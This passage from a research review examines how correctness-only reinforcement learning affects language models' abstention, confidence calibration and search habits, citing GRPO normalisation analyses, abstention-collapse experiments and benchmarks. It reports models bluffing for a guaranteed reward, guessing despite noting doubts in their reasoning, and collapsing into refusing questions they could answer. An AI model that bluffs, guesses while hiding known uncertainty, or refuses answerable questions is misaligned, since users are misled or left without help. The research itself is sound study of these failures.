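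He and colleagues traced a similar failure to a detail of GRPO. When they reproduced Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier method that also put the threshold in the prompt, the abstention rates were almost the same for different thresholds. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, but it can also erase the penalty.

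In the group with five wrong answers and three abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives advantages before division of +0.625 for abstaining and −0.375 for a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 0.484. A penalty of 9 makes all three numbers nine times as large, so dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.29 and −0.77 in both cases. In any group with only two different scores, the divided advantages depend on how many answers got each score, not on how far apart the scores are.

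When a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the size of the penalty still slightly affects the divided advantages. In the original example, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 changes the divided advantage of a wrong answer from −0.90 to −1.00. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Eventually, most groups contained only one score, which gives no signal, and most of the rest contained two.

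The distortion is worst when a model has almost stopped answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action* that when a group has one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. On average, training then reinforces answering whenever the model is right more than half the time. A penalty of 9, which is meant to set the threshold for answering at 90%, therefore sets it at 50% in such groups.

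The remedy from He and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC), subtracts the average but skips the division, so a larger penalty produces a larger update. Unbounded penalties then make training unstable, so RLEC shrinks all three rewards at high thresholds. It phases in this shrinking gradually over the run. When the team applied it at full strength from the start, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds, and when they left it out, abstention rates fluctuated sharply. Restoring the division made the abstention curves for different thresholds overlap again.

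The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, drawing thresholds between 0 and 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still below the 90% requested at the highest threshold, and the shortfall was greatest on tests of obscure facts. The team also tested a larger model on competition mathematics, varying the threshold in steps of 0.01. As the threshold rose, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones.

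They also compared RLEC with RLCR, the confidence reward of Damani and colleagues, by withholding any RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds and test questions, the reward was higher for RLCR with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214) and higher for RLEC with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 to 0.236).

RLEC's range of 30 points is much wider than the 8-point range of the prompt-conditioned model in Reinforced Hesitation, but the division probably doesn't explain the difference. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves the division out. Their model also had less room to vary, because it solved 88% of the MATH problems without any penalty, whereas He and colleagues tested theirs on many questions it usually got wrong. Both results show that one model can respond to a stated threshold, but not how much of the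 response depends on the algorithm and how much on the questions.

### The race between attempts and the sure payoff

Chow's rule takes a model's success rate as given, but training changes it. A model that keeps attempting questions may improve until answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", while one that stops attempting them gets no more practice. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) develops a theory of the competition between these two outcomes. The theory applies to any reward scheme that gives one reply a guaranteed reward and rewards the alternative, an attempt, only if a checker accepts it. Let *b* be the guaranteed reward, *r* the reward for a successful attempt and *p* the share of attempts that succeed. The average reward for an attempt is *pr*, so in a group that contains both replies, the expected update favors attempts when *pr*/*b* is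 above 1.

In the two main tasks, a model can get the sure payoff by bluffing. One task asks whether a Python function is correct. The reply "correct" earns *b* without a check, even if the function has a bug, while "buggy" earns *r* only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. The other task asks whether a goal follows from given facts and rules, and the model can earn *b* by claiming that it does, without a valid proof. In both tasks, a model has to make the attempt to be honest about a bad item.

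In their abstention task, "I don't know" earns the sure payoff. The scores are the familiar 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to each leaves every advantage unchanged and makes the scores 1 + λ, λ and 0. So *b* is λ, *r* is 1 + λ, and the condition *pr*/*b* > 1 is again Chow's rule. In this task, a model that drifts to the sure payoff outputs "I don't know" even on questions it could answer correctly.

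The full condition for a step towards honesty in the main tasks is

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ.

The symbol *p̃* is a success rate that gives most weight to items on which the model still wavers. If the model makes an attempt with probability *h*, the item has weight *h*(1 − *h*), because a group rarely contains both replies when *h* is near 0 or 1. The term κ is the pull from items on which the sure reply happens to be right, such as functions without bugs. Training on those items correctly strengthens the reply "correct", and some of the effect spills over onto buggy functions. In full,

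κ = *sW*ₒ*c*/(*W*ₜ*b*),

where *W*ₒ and *W*ₜ are the total weights of the items on which the sure reply is right and wrong, *c* is what the model loses on average by giving the other reply when the sure one is right, and *s* measures the spillover. If *s* is 0, updates on one set of items don't affect the other. If *s* is 1, they affect both sets equally.

Before reinforcement learning, *s* measured between 0.89 and 1.03, so an update on one item moved the model's verdict on all items almost equally, as if it had adjusted one general inclination. Self-knowledge requires verdicts that move differently on different questions. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't measure the spillover for "I don't know", and κ drops out in their abstention task because it has no set of questions on which abstaining is the right answer.

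The code experiments show that the spillover can be strong. One model flagged 66% of buggy programs before training. At a *pr*/*b* of 1.25, where training should favor attempts in the long run, that share fell to 0% by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100. When trained only on buggy programs, the model flagged all of them by step 20, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy. Rewarding attempts too heavily did similar damage. At a *pr*/*b* of 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%.

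The simple threshold of 1 still predicted most outcomes. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with almost no attempts. For six of the seven, the researchers found a ratio at which every run collapsed and a higher one at which every run survived. The threshold of 1 lay between these ratios in four cases and above both in the other two, where some runs survived even though attempts initially earned less reward than the sure reply.

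Some runs that started below the threshold kept their honest verdicts because their attempts improved during training. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but better attempts no longer increased it. On one version of the logic task, at a starting *pr*/*b* of 0.95, all four runs with the checker lost many of their honest verdicts and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their success rate had risen from 77% to about 87%, which raised the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

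A model of the race, fitted to other runs, predicted that in a new experiment the lottery runs would collapse and each of the three runs with the checker would have a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. All three lottery runs collapsed, and none of the runs with the checker recovered.

For the abstention task, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems. When it answered, it got 70.1% of the training problems right, which puts the predicted threshold at a penalty of 2.34. At penalties of about 0.6 and 1.9, the trained model abstained on 1–3% of problems. At about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including the ones it had always solved before. At about 2.9, slightly above the predicted threshold, it still answered 94%. Within 40 steps, its accuracy when answering had risen above the 75% required at that penalty. This is what the race predicts, but the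 researchers did not run a lottery to confirm the cause.

These results count against the idea that a penalty automatically teaches a model to know what it does not know. Chow's rule compares the threshold with the success rate on each question, but in these runs, whether the model answered nearly everything or nothing depended largely on its average success rate.

The race may also explain the spike in Reinforced Hesitation. At a penalty of 10, the model may have kept attempting enough easy puzzles to improve and start answering again, while at 20 it may have stopped attempting them before it could improve. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest this mechanism, but testing it would require a lottery version of the puzzle experiment.

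The evidence is limited in places. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Most of the measured endpoints of the threshold ranges come from a single run each, as does every setting in the code task. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in the order of their training data had different outcomes. All the runs used GRPO without the division. The researchers calculate that including it would move one of their logic thresholds from 1 to about 0.77, but they did not test this.

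### Getting stuck in total abstention

Under a correctness-only reward, a group of eight abstentions gives no more signal than a group of eight wrong answers. If a model answers a question only once in a thousand tries, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain an answer, so training will rarely have an answer to reward, even if the model knows the correct one.

Many training runs include a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the model's starting version and so should pull a model that originally answered most questions back towards answering. Che and colleagues prove that this pull can fail when the model rarely answers. If the model answers with probability *a*, both the push from the reward and the pull from the KL penalty carry the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but about 0.0001 when *a* is 0.0001. The KL penalty grows as the model drifts, but much too slowly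 to offset the shrinking factor.

The theory requires three conditions for the collapse. First, answering everything must lose points on average. Second, the questions must share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, so that training on one question affects the others. Third, abstaining must be a separate action available during training. If a model could adjust its decision on each question independently, it would come close to Chow's rule. Because the mechanism is shared, training on the many questions the model gets wrong can make it abstain on the ones it gets right. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards 0, so a developer who watches only that curve sees steady improvement.

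The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of short factual questions where answering every one would lose points overall. The model's first token committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 held-out questions that it could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong. The median then stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from those questions had caused the model to refuse questions it could usually answer.

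In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed into abstention just as quickly, stayed near a 0.01% chance of answering for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. By the end, it was again certain to answer the median question, although its average probability of answering was only 0.65. Total abstention can therefore be temporary, but most training runs would stop long before the model recovered.

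The test's design made collapse more likely than it may be elsewhere. The model decided whether to answer before it wrote any working, so it could not try the question and notice that it was failing, the process GradientDissenter describes. Che and colleagues did not test models that abstain in their own words after reasoning.

They suggest two reasons why TruthRL avoided the problem. It used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and dividing by the standard deviation leaves that penalty at 1 even when the model rarely answers. Its training questions may also have been easy enough for the model to gain points on average by answering all of them. The second reason is uncertain. Before training, TruthRL's Qwen model answered 30.6% of CRAG questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly without retrieved documents, so attempts lost points on average on the test questions. After training, it still answered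 about a third of them.

One way to prevent collapse is to delay the pressure to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov propose rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward only once the model's success rate has improved enough to support the reduction. On the harder version of their logic task, three runs trained this way ended 78–82% honest, while three runs that used the lower reward from the start ended 20–47% honest. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves.

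KARL, a method by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to "I don't know". They found that a fixed three-valued reward made models settle early in training into abstaining too often. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, KARL addresses this by first letting the model explore what it can answer and then, in a separate stage, calibrating when it should abstain.

Che and colleagues go further by removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence. After training, a rule withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. Like RLCR, their reward combines the Brier score with a correctness reward, which has twice the weight. Since the model always reports a confidence, the training signal can't disappear as it does when answers become rare. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions it answered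 rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers used a trained classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so these runs don't show that the model could state its confidence in words.

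## What happens when only correct answers are rewarded

The simplest way to test GradientDissenter's argument is to train models on correctness alone and then give them questions they can't answer. If the models say "I don't know" less often after training, that wouldn't refute the argument, because a model trained this way may recognize that it doesn't know the answer and guess anyway.

### Training on solvable problems

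Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran this test on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 answerable problems from mathematics competitions and rewarded only correct answers. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward.

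To test the trained models on problems that looked solvable but weren't, the team had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini edit competition problems in one of five ways: deleting a key condition, making one vague, adding an unrealistic one, asking about something not in the problem, or deleting the question. It could choose the type of edit, or skip the problem if any edit would be too obvious, such as one that made a clock show 25:15.

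In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. An edited version leaves out the starting number, so 7 is still possible, but so is 37, erased from the integers 27 to 44. Given the edited version, a model rewarded only for correct answers assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

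Two of the researchers checked 300 random edits and judged 87% of o3-mini's correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Such problems are hard even for experts to judge, and the reviewers' agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The faulty edits shouldn't affect the results, because people had verified all 246 problems in the test set, SUM. The team added 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. The table shows how often the models replied "I don't know" after training.

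| Model | UMWP (word problems) | SelfAware (factual) | SUM (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The models rarely abstained even before training, with average rates between 0 and about 20%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%, and Shi and colleagues report that training could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%. A reply counted as a refusal only if its final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that pointed out the missing condition and then gave a number counted as having answered.

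The team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, where GRPO uses a group average. "I don't know" still earns less than that estimate whenever the model has some chance of being right, so PPO discourages abstaining too.

These results are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they appear. All three test sets contain unanswerable questions, but every training problem had an answer, so the models had no reason to learn to look for missing conditions. When the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing them, three of the four models refused most unanswerable questions.

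The closest evidence on unknown questions comes from TruthRL's two-valued reward and from Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH run without a penalty. In both cases, the trained models almost never abstained, although the training sets included questions they couldn't answer and the prompts allowed "I don't know".

### Reasoning models on AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* covers more kinds of question and more models. It combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions in total. The model should answer some of them and abstain on the rest for one of six reasons: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the facts may have changed since the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intention is unclear. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains when it should. A language model judges the replies, and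 its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

The researchers evaluated 20 models, including two that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. The two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the main subjects of their reasoning training. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, they often invented one and then solved the problem.

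Both reasoning models were trained to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, without reinforcement learning, so the 24% may not be an effect of outcome training. They may have picked up a behavior that outcome rewards had produced in the stronger model, or they may have learned it from examples in which every problem had a solution.

A second comparison in *AbstentionBench* isolates the reinforcement learning stage. It uses Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The first two stages, fine-tuning on example answers and training on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly improved abstention, though recall on questions with missing context fell sharply during fine-tuning. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct results on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, lowered abstention.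 Results were consistent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

This is good evidence that training on correctness alone makes models abstain less, because the copies from before and after the last stage differ only in that training. But it comes from one family of models, and most of the benchmark's questions have no answer, rather than an answer the model doesn't know.

More reasoning didn't help either. The team stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and forced it to answer. With higher limits, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but its recall stayed flat on one set of unanswerable problems and fell on another. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning the researchers couldn't inspect.

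The models' working often contained doubts that the final answer left out. When the judge also read the working, it found more expressions of uncertainty but also flagged more answerable questions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to question itself at length. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognize that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall on *AbstentionBench* with little loss of precision, which also suggests that some failures to abstain are a matter of habit.

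### Better confidence and fewer admissions of ignorance

If outcome training mainly changes what a model will say, its stated confidence might still improve. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested this by comparing models at three stages. The first were ordinary instruction-tuned models. The second had learned to reason by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The third were distilled models that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. DeepCoder, with 14 billion parameters, was trained on programming, and Skywork, with 32 billion, was trained on mathematics.

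The researchers asked each model for its best guess and its confidence. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is closer to a measure of self-knowledge than calibration is.

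The table compares results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column shows how many questions each model declined on SimpleQA and a second factual test, FreshQA.

| Model | AIME error | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA error | SimpleQA AUROC | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.760 | 0.670 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 1,136 |
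| 14B, distilled | 0.342 | 0.847 | 0.719 | 0.613 | 102 |
| 14B, distilled, then RL | 0.222 | 0.873 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 103 |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 2,492 |
| 32B, distilled | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 | 76 |
| 32B, distilled, then RL | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 63 |

On the competition problems, both measures improved at each stage. After reinforcement learning, calibration also improved on the two science tests and on general reasoning puzzles, which neither developer had trained on. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit generalizes.

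Part of the improvement in calibration doesn't require any new self-knowledge. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. On AIME, this gives an average confidence of 81% for the distilled 14B model and 80% after reinforcement learning, while accuracy rose from 47% to 58%. Confidence stayed about the same, so the gap narrowed because the model answered more questions correctly. The same calculation gives almost unchanged confidence on the science test GPQA and on the reasoning puzzles.

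The Skywork result is more persuasive because the model's AUROC on AIME rose from 0.813 to 0.928 even though its accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Its confidence had become a better guide to which answers were right. On GPQA, however, its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.798 to 0.790. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary correctness-only training harmed calibration, so such training does not reliably produce the improvement.

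On SimpleQA, AUROC hardly changed at any stage, including reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics. No model's confidence distinguished its right factual answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Calibration got worse with distillation and then partly or fully recovered.

The number of declined questions fell by 91% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Almost all of the drop came at the distillation stage, which left little for reinforcement learning to reduce. The distilled models in the table started from raw pre-trained models, which had never learned to decline, so the researchers also tested two that started from instruction-tuned models. These also declined far fewer questions than the models they started from (43 compared with 2,492, and 78 compared with 1,107). One of them was the R1 Distill Llama 70B from *AbstentionBench*. DeepSeek-R1, a large model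 that did go through reinforcement learning, declined 81 questions and DeepSeek-V3 declined 480, but reinforcement learning is not the only difference between them.

The 14B model trained with reinforcement learning answered questions that its instruction-tuned counterpart had generally been right to decline. It got 2.75% of them right, compared with 10% of the questions both models attempted. Its calibration error on the declined questions was 0.69, which implies an average stated confidence of about 70%.

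A model's confidence can become better calibrated on reasoning tasks even as the model admits ignorance less often on factual ones, because stating confidence and declining to answer are different behaviors. A model asked for a best guess and a confidence can express doubt with a low number, so it has less reason to decline, and the calibration figures for factual questions exclude the ones it declined. A correctness-only reward also affects the two behaviors differently. It favors guessing over "I don't know" but doesn't score stated confidence, which can improve or deteriorate as a by-product of other changes.

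The tasks also differ in how much evidence the model has about whether its answer is right. A long calculation may include failed approaches or conflicting results, and its length can also be a clue. On the science questions, longer working was associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. A model trying to recall the population of a parish has little working to examine. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could therefore teach a model to recognize signs of error in its reasoning without making it better at judging which facts it has stored.

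Reasoning models do not always decline fewer questions. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated on factual questions than GPT-4o and also declined more of them. OpenAI has not published o1's reward function, so o1 may have declined more because of something in its training other than rewards for correct answers.

### Telling models about the penalty

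A model trained on correctness alone might still abstain sensibly if told that wrong answers lose points. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Kimi K2. They told each model to maximize its expected score, where a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. A control prompt allowed abstention without mentioning a penalty.

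A penalty of 100 means a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical questions from MedQA, the models never abstained in about 70,000 replies across the five conditions, and their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 100, even a model with a 6% error rate averages about −5 points per question, while one that always says "I don't know" gets 0. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, the models almost never abstained, and their error rates hardly changed.

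The models responded more to the penalty for wrong answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions hard enough to keep their accuracy between 24% and 74%. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions without a penalty and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Some models therefore adjusted, but far too little. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is nearly certain, yet GPT-4o still answered almost four-fifths of the questions. The reasoning models tested showed no advantage and were sometimes among the least responsive.

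Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override a habit learned in training. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 received a problem about two people's salaries that gave only one person's raise. It noted the ambiguity and the penalty, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but still answered 99,076.92. The researchers count this answer as wrong, although it is correct if both salaries rose by the same 40%, the most natural reading of the problem. Some other answers marked wrong may therefore also be correct, and with a penalty of 100, even a few such cases have a large effect on the score.

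The experiment measures whether models act on a stated penalty more than it measures self-knowledge. Even a model that knows only that it gets some medical questions wrong should decline every MedQA question at a penalty of 100. A model that still answers some of them may be overestimating its accuracy, ignoring the scoring rule, or treating an exam question as a demand for an answer. The test also does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because several of the models were not reasoning models and developers had trained all of them in several stages.

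### Abstention in current models

The best recent figures for deployed models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm updated in October 2026. Its questions all have answers, so the ones a model misses are ones it doesn't know. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

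Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

The published figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined or partly answered the rest. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon if only correct answers counted, but Carbon would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half a point.

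Carbon must also be declining mostly questions it would have got wrong. It was right on about 93% of the questions it answered, so if it had been declining questions at random, it could have answered about 93% of the whole test correctly, far more than the record of 68%. A rule such as "decline obscure topics" could account for part of this selectivity, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

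Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. Before the October 2026 revision, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 44. But higher scores don't always come from better abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's score in June to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. By contrast, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, that hallucination had improved markedly compared with Sonnet 4.6.

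The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so it can rise even as the model makes fewer errors. A model with 50% right answers and a hallucination rate of 40% gets 20% of all questions wrong. If it learns more facts and reaches 65% right with a rate of 50%, it gets only 17.5% wrong. A very low rate can also mean that a model declines nearly everything. On the earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

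Readers also can't tell from these figures how outcome training affects abstention, because the developers don't publish their training recipes. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. Carbon may abstain often because of an abstention reward, fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know", or an instruction added at deployment. Fable 5.1 may answer readily because its training rewarded only correct answers or because its developers chose to give users a best guess. Some entries also combine answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5, for example, handed over to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the benchmark's questions. To attribute a change in abstention to outcome rewards, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after that stage of training. Tülu's developers released such copies, but the developers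 of these models have not.

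## Using self-knowledge to decide when to search or think longer

Rewarding only correct answers can encourage a model to act on its doubts, even though it gives the model no reason to say "I don't know". A model that is unsure of the parish's population could search for the census, check a figure it half remembers, or spend longer trying to recall it.

### What a search has to cost

Self-knowledge is rewarded only if searching is sometimes the worse choice, as in the earlier worked example, where each search carried a penalty. Searching can also be worse when misleading results replace a right answer with a wrong one. A limit on searches is a weaker incentive than a penalty. If a developer allows three searches per question, the model can't save unused ones for another question, so looking up a single fact still carries no penalty. The limit matters only when a question combines several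 facts and looking up a known one leaves too few searches for the rest. Limits on the length of reasoning work the same way. A model that uses up its tokens on a hopeless question loses nothing, because it couldn't have used them on a different question.

### Search agents trained only on correctness

Search-R1, a 2025 method, trains a model to write search queries as it reasons and rewards only correct final answers. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on seven sets of factual questions. The model searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory.

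Other teams tracked how this habit develops during training. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent on outcomes alone, and by step 50 the agent searched in nearly every attempt. The share of searches made after it had already found enough evidence rose to about half. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) followed questions that a model answered correctly at step 20. By step 240, the model used more searches on the same questions and got some of them wrong because of misleading search results.

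Results in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) suggest why the training didn't favor selective search. The paper counts a question as easy if the untrained model got it right at least once in several attempts without searching. On easy questions from the two datasets that supply Search-R1's training questions, a 7B model trained without search scored 62.5% (Natural Questions) and 64.1% (HotpotQA), while Search-R1 scored 65.6% and 68.2%. Searching helped slightly even on questions the model could answer unaided, so always searching was a good policy.

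The same habit lowered accuracy on a third dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Search-R1 got only 35.4% of easy questions right, compared with 57.2% for the model without search. Knowing when not to search would have helped on those questions, but the training questions had provided little incentive to learn it.

GradientDissenter also expects the model to note its ignorance in its written reasoning. Lin and colleagues had two language models read 500 transcripts from a smaller Search-R1 model and look for explicit judgments about whether its own knowledge was sufficient. The Search-R1 model had learned to search, but it made such a judgment in about 7% of the transcripts.

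### Rewards for searching less

Huang and colleagues tried to correct this with a method called IKEA. A right answer earns 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.2, which shrinks with each search. A wrong answer earns 0 without a search and 0.05 with one, so training still encourages the model to look up what it doesn't know. Half of the training questions are easy and half are hard. The table shows their results averaged over four datasets.

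| Model and method | Right | Searches per easy question | Searches per hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B instruction-tuned, Search-R1 | 45.0% | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7B instruction-tuned, IKEA | 50.1% | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| 7B pre-trained only, IKEA | 51.1% | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 3B instruction-tuned, IKEA | 48.4% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 3B pre-trained only, IKEA | 48.6% | 1.06 | 1.14 |

Only one of the four IKEA runs clearly separated easy questions from hard ones, and it wasn't the most accurate. The other three searched about once on nearly every question. They reduced searches mostly by dropping second and third ones, which doesn't require the model to know what it has memorized.

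The 0.05 for searching before a wrong answer may be to blame. When every attempt in a group is wrong, that bonus is the only difference between the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it count as much as a large reward would. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the 3B instruction-tuned run, the model averaged 0.56 searches on easy questions and 0.97 on hard ones. Accuracy fell to about 46%. (The published average, 43.2%, appears to count one score of 21% as 0.21%.)

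In another run, they trained the 3B model only on easy questions. It searched much less overall, but still searched more on hard test questions (0.72 times per question) than on easy ones (0.27). The training questions gave it little practice in telling the two apart, so it probably had some of this ability already. The prompt told it to search when it was unsure, which may have been enough to make it use that ability.

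Lin and colleagues compared several rewards on one 3B model. The simplest reduces the reward for a right answer by 0.05 per search. Another adds a bonus when the model searches on questions it usually got wrong before training, or answers the others from memory. Their method, AdaSearch, trains the model to answer with and without search, then labels each question by whether at least half of the model's answers from memory were right. In a second stage, the model reasons about whether it knows enough to answer and gets a point if its conclusion matches the label.

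Balanced accuracy in the table averages how often the model relies on memory when memory is enough and how often it searches when memory is not enough. A model that always searches scores 50%.

| Method | Right | Searches per question | Balanced accuracy of the decision | Right when using memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | 50.0% | – |
| Deduction per search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 69.7% | 36.1% |
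| Bonus for the right decision | 34.1% | 1.00 | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 0.88 | 70.3% | 45.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 76.3% | 45.1% |

All four alternatives made better decisions than Search-R1 about when to search, but they got fewer answers right. Even AdaSearch's model was wrong more than half the time when it chose to answer from memory. Huang and colleagues had found IKEA more accurate than Search-R1, but half of their test questions were easy, which favors a model that uses its memory. AdaSearch's second stage also doesn't test whether rewarding correct answers produces self-knowledge, because it rewards the self-assessment directly.

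Raising the deduction fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25, reduced the average number of searches surprisingly little, from 0.77 to 0.67. The division by the standard deviation could also explain this.

A uniform deduction can also suppress searches that the model needs. Chen and colleagues tested OTC-PO, an earlier method that reduces the reward for a right answer as the number of tool calls rises, on a 4B model. On questions that need one fact, accuracy stayed at about 55% while searches fell from 1.41 to 1.02 per question. On questions that combine several facts, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. Their own method samples attempts with and without search, then trains the model to imitate a successful attempt that used few searches. On the questions that combine several facts, it reached 46.8% accuracy and reduced searches from 3.16 to 2.60 per question.

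### A boundary that moves during training

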